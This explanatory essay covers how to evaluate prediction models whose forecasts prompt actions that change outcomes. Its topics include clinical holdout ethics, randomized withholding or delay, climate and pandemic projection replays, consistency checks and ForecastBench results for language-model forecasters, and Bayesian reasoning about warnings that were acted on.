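A doctor with an accurate risk score has a duty to use it for the patient in the room. But if every doctor does so, developers will train the next version on outcomes that treatment has changed, and later patients will get a worse score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a conflict between individual and common welfare. To fulfil the duty to do good, a doctor should use the score for each patient, but a medical regulator should choose whatever keeps it accurate for everybody.

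Asking patients for consent can make the holdout unrepresentative, because volunteers differ from other patients. A score trained on volunteers may be less accurate for the groups that rarely volunteer. The groups that volunteer most would also bear most of the harm. Chislett and colleagues add that consent does not excuse exposing a patient to serious danger. They conclude that a representative holdout has to do without individual consent, but they would consider doing so only if the outcome poses no immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a vulnerable state. They also warn that going without consent could damage trust in the health system.

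Clinical trials usually rest on *equipoise*, meaning uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that equipoise can exist only when a score is new. Once doctors know that the score helps, withholding it leaves patients worse off on average, and if it doesn't help, nobody should be using it. They defend holdouts on the grounds that a holdout aims to keep care working well, while a trial mainly aims to gain knowledge. This defence suits holdouts used for retraining better than those used only to check accuracy, since the aim of a check is to gain knowledge. But a score that was accurate five years ago may not be accurate now, and that uncertainty is close to equipoise.

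The choice of unit also matters ethically. Drawing individual patients at random gives the most representative sample and does not systematically burden any group. The doctor then sees scores for some patients but not others, and a patient who doesn't know about the draw may assume the doctor has every available tool. Drawing whole clinics or regions gives all patients in one place the same care and lets doctors there use every tool they have. But care then depends on where a patient lives, and a few clinics may not represent the country. Chislett and colleagues think cluster sampling can offer extra ethical safeguards if the clusters are well chosen.

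Their argument relies on held-out patients having access to the same treatments as everyone else. Testing the no-action outcome would mean denying high-risk patients the treatment itself, so it needs a much stronger justification.

### The case against withholding

The cost formula adds up harm across the whole population, so small gains to many patients can outweigh serious harm to a few. The patients who are harmed did not agree to this, and most of the benefit goes to people treated later. Many people would say that some harms are wrong to impose, however much others gain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that their formula cannot settle such cases. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, *k*₁ is effectively infinite and the holdout must be empty.

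Chislett and colleagues reject a holdout for the Epic Sepsis Model, with or without patients' consent. The model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and an alert can lead to treatment that saves a life. They are more open to a holdout for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors consider the score along with much other information, and the harm from not seeing it is likely to be small and slow to appear.

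The counterargument is that an unchecked model harms everyone it misjudges. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately exaggerated example. A group of pregnant women has a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care, and the score prompts doctors to give nearly all of them aspirin, which cuts the risk to 2%. After developers retrain the score on these outcomes, it rates such women as low-risk. This reassures doctors, and the risk rises to 70%, higher than it was without any score.

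A forecast that has become too high also does harm, by wasting effort. Suppose a change of lubricant has cut the high-risk pumps' no-action failure rate from 60% to 15%. The 180 repairs now prevent 9 failures a year instead of 90, but the repaired pumps still fail at 10%, so the utility sees no change in them. The improvement is visible only in the 20 unrepaired pumps, where there are about 3 failures instead of 12. Leaving those 20 alone now causes only one extra failure, because withholding repairs does much harm only when repairs are very effective.

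This reply shows that withholding nothing can do harm, but it does not prove that every model needs a holdout. For sepsis, a hospital can record treatments in detail, accept a range instead of a single figure for accuracy, or stop using a model that it cannot check. These options measure accuracy less well than a holdout would, but they are still the right ones for a danger as immediate as sepsis. For pumps, and for slow and mild harms in medicine, a small random holdout is easier to defend than years of unchecked forecasts. Chislett and colleagues point out that the more a patient loses by going without a score, the more other patients lose from an inaccurate one.

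### Withholding where it costs least

The utility can give different pumps different chances of going without a repair. Suppose half of the 200 high-risk pumps have a standby pump beside them, and a failure at the other half does 16 times as much damage. If one unit is the damage from a failure at a pump with a standby, leaving 10 pumps of each kind unrepaired causes 85 units of damage. Leaving 25 with a standby and 6 without one unrepaired causes about 60 units and gives the same standard error of 0.11. The evaluator then has to weight the results, counting each of the 25 as 4 pumps and each of the 6 as about 17. If the utility left only pumps with a standby unrepaired, the damage would fall further, but the estimate would no longer cover pumps without one.

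Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, study this kind of choice for social programmes. They set each person's chance of getting help so as to favour those in greatest need while still allowing an accurate estimate of the programme's average effect. If outcomes are equally variable with and without help, the variance of that estimate depends mainly on the average of

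1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of getting help. A coin toss gives 4, the lowest possible value. A chance of 80% gives 6.25 and a chance of 90% gives 11.1, so these designs need about 1.6 and 2.8 times as many people for the same precision.

Wilder and Welle tested their designs on data from the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The designs could often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting of people in need, with less than twice the sample of an ordinary randomised trial. That comparison is for trials that estimate a programme's average effect. Checking a no-action forecast requires only cases where people received no help, so only the 1/(1 − *p*) term matters, and that term grows fastest for the people the programme is most meant to reach.

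Withholding also does little harm when the decision is close. The utility in the earlier example has forecasts of every value and repairs pumps with a risk above 50%. Suppose a repair always lowers the risk to 10% and costs 0.4 times as much as a failure, so that it breaks even at 50%. Leaving a pump with a 52% risk unrepaired then has an expected net loss of 0.42 − 0.40, or 0.02 of a failure, while leaving one with a 90% risk loses 0.40. The utility could leave 20 pumps at 52% unrepaired and lose no more than it would by leaving one at 90%.

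Wilder and Welle mention *tie-breaker designs*, which randomise every case within a certain distance of the threshold. Such a design requires weaker assumptions than a regression-discontinuity comparison, but neither provides evidence about the 90% forecasts. To check those, the utility has to leave at least a few of the pumps that received them unrepaired.

### Delaying instead of refusing

Many public services already make people wait, and a random draw can decide who waits longer. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design for programmes like housing assistance. A random draw places each applicant in one of several queues, and people at higher risk have a better chance of a high-priority queue. Staff serve the queues in order of priority, and the people within each queue in order of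 arrival.

The random draw does not make treatment fully random, because treatment also depends on when people apply. If more people apply during a recession, those who miss out may be worse off in ways that nobody records. Lee and colleagues show that if arrival times are unrelated to outcomes among people with similar records, an evaluator can compare treated and untreated people directly. Otherwise, the evaluator can use only the differences in treatment that the draw created. This gives the effect of treatment on people who would be treated in some queues but not others, and leaves out people who would be treated in every queue or in none.

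Their method assumes that outcomes depend on whether people get help before the programme ends, not on when they get it. That would be false for pumps, since a repair in June cannot prevent a failure in April. Delaying a repair therefore tests the forecast for the period of the delay.

Suppose the utility delays repairs to randomly chosen high-risk pumps by three months, and that the risk is spread evenly over the year. About 20% of these pumps will fail while they wait. Over the whole year, each delay causes about 0.17 extra failures, compared with 0.5 for leaving a pump unrepaired. But each delay also provides less information, so the utility would have to delay 60 repairs to estimate the one-year failure rate as precisely as it could by leaving 20 pumps unrepaired all year. Either choice causes about 10 extra failures. Delaying repairs spreads the same harm over more pumps, which may be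 fairer when the cases are people, but the one-year estimate will be wrong if pumps tend to fail late in the year.

Hospitals can similarly delay the forecasts themselves. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh study of a score for emergency admissions that used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every group eventually gets the score but starts using it at a different, randomly chosen time. The groups still waiting show what happens without the score, though only until the rollout ends.

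### Stopping early

If cases arrive one after another, the evaluator can stop withholding as soon as the answer is clear. But checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 14% chance if the evaluator repeats it after each of five equal batches. The evaluator therefore needs a stricter threshold and should fix it in advance.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated checks of this kind on a model that forecasts hospital readmission. Each check keeps a running total of how far results fall short of the required standard and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Feng and colleagues set the limits so that a model meeting the standard had at most a 10% chance of an alarm over 4,000 patients, then made the model's forecasts go wrong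 after patient 500. Doctors could arrange a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one, and the study compared records of doctors' own choices with records in which the choice was random.

Randomising led to earlier alarms only when the fault concerned patients who had a follow-up appointment, which was the less common choice. When the fault concerned the other patients, randomising delayed the alarm because it reduced their number. A check that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. Similarly, leaving more high-risk pumps unrepaired would reveal an error in their 60% forecast sooner. Crews already leave the low-risk pumps alone, so repairing some at random would only slow down a check of their 10% forecast.

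Stopping early also distorts the estimate. Suppose the utility plans to leave two batches of 10 high-risk pumps unrepaired, one after the other, and cancels the second if 8 or more of the first batch fail. If the true failure rate is 60%, it will cancel about 17% of the time. In those cases, the observed rate will average 83%, and an accurate forecast of 60% will look much too low. Across all outcomes, the estimate averages 62%, so the overall bias is small. The utility should report the stopping rule with the result, and should not treat a figure from a test that stopped early as if the test had been completed.

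Stopping early saves little if outcomes take a long time to appear. If the utility is testing a one-year forecast, it may have left all 20 pumps unrepaired before it learns that any of them lasted the year. It could repair the surviving pumps halfway through, but then it would never learn whether they would have lasted the full year without repair.

### Using trials that already exist

Sometimes another study has already withheld the action, as the Michigan Medicine trial of telephone calls did. In the pre-eclampsia example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues took their figure for the effect of aspirin from a placebo-controlled trial in high-risk pregnancies. An evaluator with access to that trial's records could compare the score's forecasts with what happened to the women on placebo, without denying aspirin to anyone new. The result would apply to high-risk women who agreed to join a trial at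 that time, and could not show whether the score correctly rates other women as low-risk. A measure of ranking such as the AUC would probably look worse than in the whole population, because the risks of the women in the trial were more alike. The check would also be out of date if risks have changed since the trial, but a new holdout could test for that with far fewer women than a new trial would need.

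## Forecasts of single events that cannot be left alone

Suppose the water utility also owns a dam. In November, the AI forecasts a 60% chance that the dam will fail by spring if the reservoir stays full. The utility lowers the water and the dam holds. No responsible operator would decide at random whether to act on such a warning, and there is no group of similar dams to compare this one with. Epidemics, financial crises and wars present the same difficulty.

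The dam's survival does not show what would have happened with a full reservoir, so without further assumptions the risk of failure without action could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Even if the utility had done nothing, one outcome would have been weak evidence for choosing between the forecasts of 60% and 15%. Failure is four times as likely if the true risk is 60% as if it is 15%, and survival is about half as likely (0.40/0.85). An evaluator would want several such outcomes and here has none, so any evidence has to be indirect.

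### Replaying the forecast with the actions people took

A forecast that assumes certain actions can be wrong because people acted differently or because the model was flawed. To separate these causes, an evaluator can enter the actions people actually took into the model, run it again and score the new result.

Climate projections depend on assumptions about emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to foresee. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten agreed with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. The researchers then corrected for *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They did not rerun the old models, but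 calculated how strongly each one responded to human forcing:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubling CO₂. They compared this with the same ratio in the observations, and 14 of the 17 projections agreed.

The best-known case is the middle scenario from James Hansen's 1988 model, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. The scenario's climate forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Adjusting for that difference (1.54 / 1.27) reduces the overestimate to roughly 21%, which is within the margin of error.

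The correction also showed that some projections were accurate partly by luck. One 1970 projection's skill score for temperature fell from 0.91 to 0.41 after the correction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Several models of that period included no greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made their forcing too low. They also left out the slow warming of the oceans, which made their response too strong, and the two errors partly cancelled. Across all the projections, the average skill score was 0.69 with or without the correction.

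The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several research teams, published four scenarios in each round, for example by pairing high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) evaluated 14 rounds in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They scored the scenarios that had come closest to reality instead of rerunning the models, and they dropped all weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant. That left 31% of the projected weeks, counting each scenario separately.

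The combined projection's 95% intervals contained about 79% of the outcomes, compared with about 41% for a typical single model. Its error was 39–58% lower than that of a forecast of no change, but 41–104% higher than that of ordinary four-week-ahead forecasts, which could usually draw on more recent data.

The scenario whose assumptions were closest to what happened should usually have scored best if choosing it removed the error due to wrong assumptions. It scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which Howerton and colleagues take as a sign that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They suggest that rerunning the models with what is now known might be a better test. They also lacked good data on how closely people followed rules such as social distancing, so they could not tell which scenario was closest on some of the actions that mattered most.

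Central banks face the same problem whenever they publish an inflation forecast that assumes a particular path for interest rates. Suppose a bank forecasts 3.0% inflation if its rate stays at 4%. It then raises the rate to 5%, and inflation comes out at 2.2%. The forecast looks 0.8 points too high. But if the same model forecasts 2.4% inflation with a rate of 5%, the error is only 0.2 points after accounting for the rate rise.

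The bank also has to decide what else to update. If it raised the rate because oil prices had jumped, a replay with the new rate and the old oil price will put inflation too low. If it also enters the oil price and every other surprise, it excuses the forecaster for failing to foresee them. A reasonable rule is to replace only what the forecast explicitly assumed, which requires writing down those assumptions before release. Replaying a language model also requires a copy saved before the event and cut off from later news, since a newer version might have been trained on reports of the outcome.

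Replay tests a model's forecasts only for the action people took. Suppose the AI gives the dam a 60% chance of failing with the reservoir full and a 3% chance with it lowered, while a rival model gives 15% and 3%. If people lower the reservoir and the dam survives, that outcome fits both models equally well. Replay can't show which model's forecast for the full reservoir was more accurate.

The climate study had a similar limit. Hansen's low-emissions scenario, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, came from the same model as the middle scenario but failed the corrected comparison. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this to their method, which becomes unreliable when the assumed path is very different from the real one. Howerton and colleagues did not assess the projected difference between acting and not acting, although they say it matters most to someone deciding on an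 intervention.

### Scoring what the action cannot yet have reached

Lowering a reservoir takes time, so the AI can make forecasts for the days before the lowering has any effect. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that seepage through the dam will double within three days, while a sceptical engineer gives 10%. If seepage doubles before the water has dropped noticeably, the result favours the AI by eight to one. By comparison, the failure of the dam would favour a forecast of 60% over one of 15% by only four to one. Lowering the water may also let engineers inspect the structure and see whether the leak has eroded it. Neither check tests the last step of the forecast, which is how often a dam in that condition fails.

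In an epidemic, most people who enter hospital in the next few days are already infected, so a lockdown that starts today can hardly change their number. The Covid-19 forecasters whom Boeken and colleagues mention chose short horizons for this reason. The range of usable horizons can be narrow, because people may stay at home as soon as they hear a warning, before any official measure, and because forecasts lose accuracy quickly. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub forecast one to four weeks ahead and flagged its own four-week forecasts of cases and hospital admissions as unreliable.

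A good short-range record may not carry over to longer horizons. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 12 weeks of 1,339 measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). They tended to extend the early growth too far, so the upper end of their range was much too high in ordinary seasons. An evaluator who chose a model for its two-week accuracy would tend to get a worse one at 20 weeks. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the reversal at 20 weeks.

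The same reversal appeared in artificial epidemics, but an intervention that the models had no information about ended the growth, so those scores have the same outcome bias as the naive pump score. The measles records are better evidence because no vaccination campaign cut those epidemics short.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers and a colleague, scored forecasts against 1,000 reruns of each simulated world. In a strategy game where the earlier paper had found the reversal, more capable models now gave better numerical forecasts at every horizon, so the reversal is not a general rule. But the study also found serious long-range errors on the measles records. At 20 weeks, 82% of outcomes were above a level that the models had given them only a 25% chance of exceeding.

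### Checking whether the answers fit together

We can find some errors without observing an outcome. Suppose the AI forecasts what would happen this winter if the reservoir stayed full. It gives a 50% chance of heavy rain, a 90% chance that the dam fails if heavy rain comes, and a 30% chance of both heavy rain and dam failure. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so at least one of the three is wrong. This check works even though the utility has lowered the reservoir.

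Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its not happening, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing. For 99% and 11%, which also add up to 110%, it is 0.057, because the same 10-point excess is a worse mistake near certainty.

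They applied the rules to forecasters built from eight language models of the time, using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles. They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
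| Two differently worded versions get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

*Correlation between violations, measured by guaranteed profit, and Brier score.*

The rule that the dam forecasts broke was one of the most informative checks, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the simplest check tended to be less accurate. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. But errors on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best checks were more informative than general ability alone. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues caution that later models may not follow the same pattern.

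They also tried adjusting a forecaster's answers to related questions to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted answers followed the rules used for the adjustment more closely, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Consistency is therefore a much less useful test once developers train for it.

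A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong, because the check compares its answers only with one another, not with what happens. Suppose one forecaster gives the full dam a 90% chance of failing with heavy rain and a 30% chance without it, while another gives 25% and 5%. If both put the chance of heavy rain at 50%, their overall forecasts of failure are 60% and 15%. Both forecasters are consistent, so the check gives no reason to prefer either.

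### Track records on questions nobody acts on

An evaluator might also trust the dam forecast because the AI has been right about other things. On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

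The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, criticises the comparison for using these fixed forecasts and for not letting the superforecasters discuss and update their answers as they normally would. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving people and AI systems the same current questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

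These results show how well AI systems forecast what will happen, including whatever people do to prevent it. An AI could correctly forecast a 1% risk for hundreds of well-maintained dams without knowing what would happen if the engineers did nothing, but the 60% forecast depends on knowing that.

There is some evidence that answering conditional questions and answering ordinary ones are different skills. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not give the effect of an action. For example, operators tend to lower the water when a dam is already in trouble, so dams may fail more often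 after the water is lowered even if lowering it helps.

In a simulation, an evaluator can observe what happens both with and without an intervention. Lee and colleagues described the first 20 days of an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and asked language models how many more would catch the disease by day 40 or 60. They asked again with a vaccine given to 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each case. All 23 models beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Among the 17 models that also had ForecastBench scores, the correlation between accuracy on that benchmark and accuracy under vaccination was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to establish whether a good benchmark score is a useful guide to a model's forecasts about interventions.

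Rare disasters are a particular concern. In simulated cities, Lee and colleagues asked about events with a true probability of at most 5%, averaging 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Some overestimation is unavoidable when an evaluator selects questions for their low probabilities, because a forecaster with incomplete information will be too high more often than too low. The size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked. Even so, a model that does well on everyday questions could still overestimate the risk of a rare disaster such as a dam failure.

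### A warning followed by a quiet winter

Suppose the utility thinks it equally likely that the AI is a good forecaster or an alarmist. If it is good, the dam's risk with a full reservoir really is 60%. If it is an alarmist, the risk is only 5%. Lowering the water prevents a fraction *e* of the failures that would otherwise occur. After a winter without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [1 − 0.60(1 − *e*)] / [1 − 0.05(1 − *e*)],

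where the odds are the probability that the AI is good divided by the probability that it is an alarmist.

If lowering the water prevents 95% of failures, the probability of a quiet winter is 97% (1 − 0.60 × 0.05) with a good forecaster and 99.75% with an alarmist. A quiet winter should therefore lower the utility's belief that the AI is good from 50% to 49.3%.

| Failures prevented by the action | Chance of a quiet winter, good forecaster | Chance of a quiet winter, alarmist | Belief that the AI is good afterwards |
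|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 97.5% | 42% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.75% | 49% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The better the action works, the less anyone can learn from the quiet winter about whether the warning was accurate. Critics who call the warning a false alarm and supporters who say it saved the town are both reading far too much into that winter. If the utility never acted, three quiet winters after three such warnings would reduce its belief in the AI from 50% to below 10%. If it always took an action that prevents 95% of failures, the same reduction would take 79 quiet winters.

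A dam failure would be much stronger evidence than a quiet winter. If the dam broke despite the lower water, the odds that the AI is right would rise twelvefold, and the utility's belief that it is right would go from 50% to 92%. But even if the AI is right, the chance of a failure is only 3%, so almost all of the utility's final opinion has to come from earlier evidence. If the AI's record had already raised the utility's belief to 80%, a quiet winter would lower it only to 79.5%.

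The utility may not need to know whether the AI is good or an alarmist. Lowering the water reduces the risk of failure by 57 percentage points if the AI is good and by 4.75 points if it is an alarmist. If a failure would cost 50 times as much as lowering the water, lowering it is worthwhile in both cases. The utility needs to know which kind of AI it has only when lowering the water costs between about 5% and 57% of the damage from a failure. In that range, a utility that received one such warning a year and always acted on it could need most of a century of winters without a failure to recognise an alarmist.
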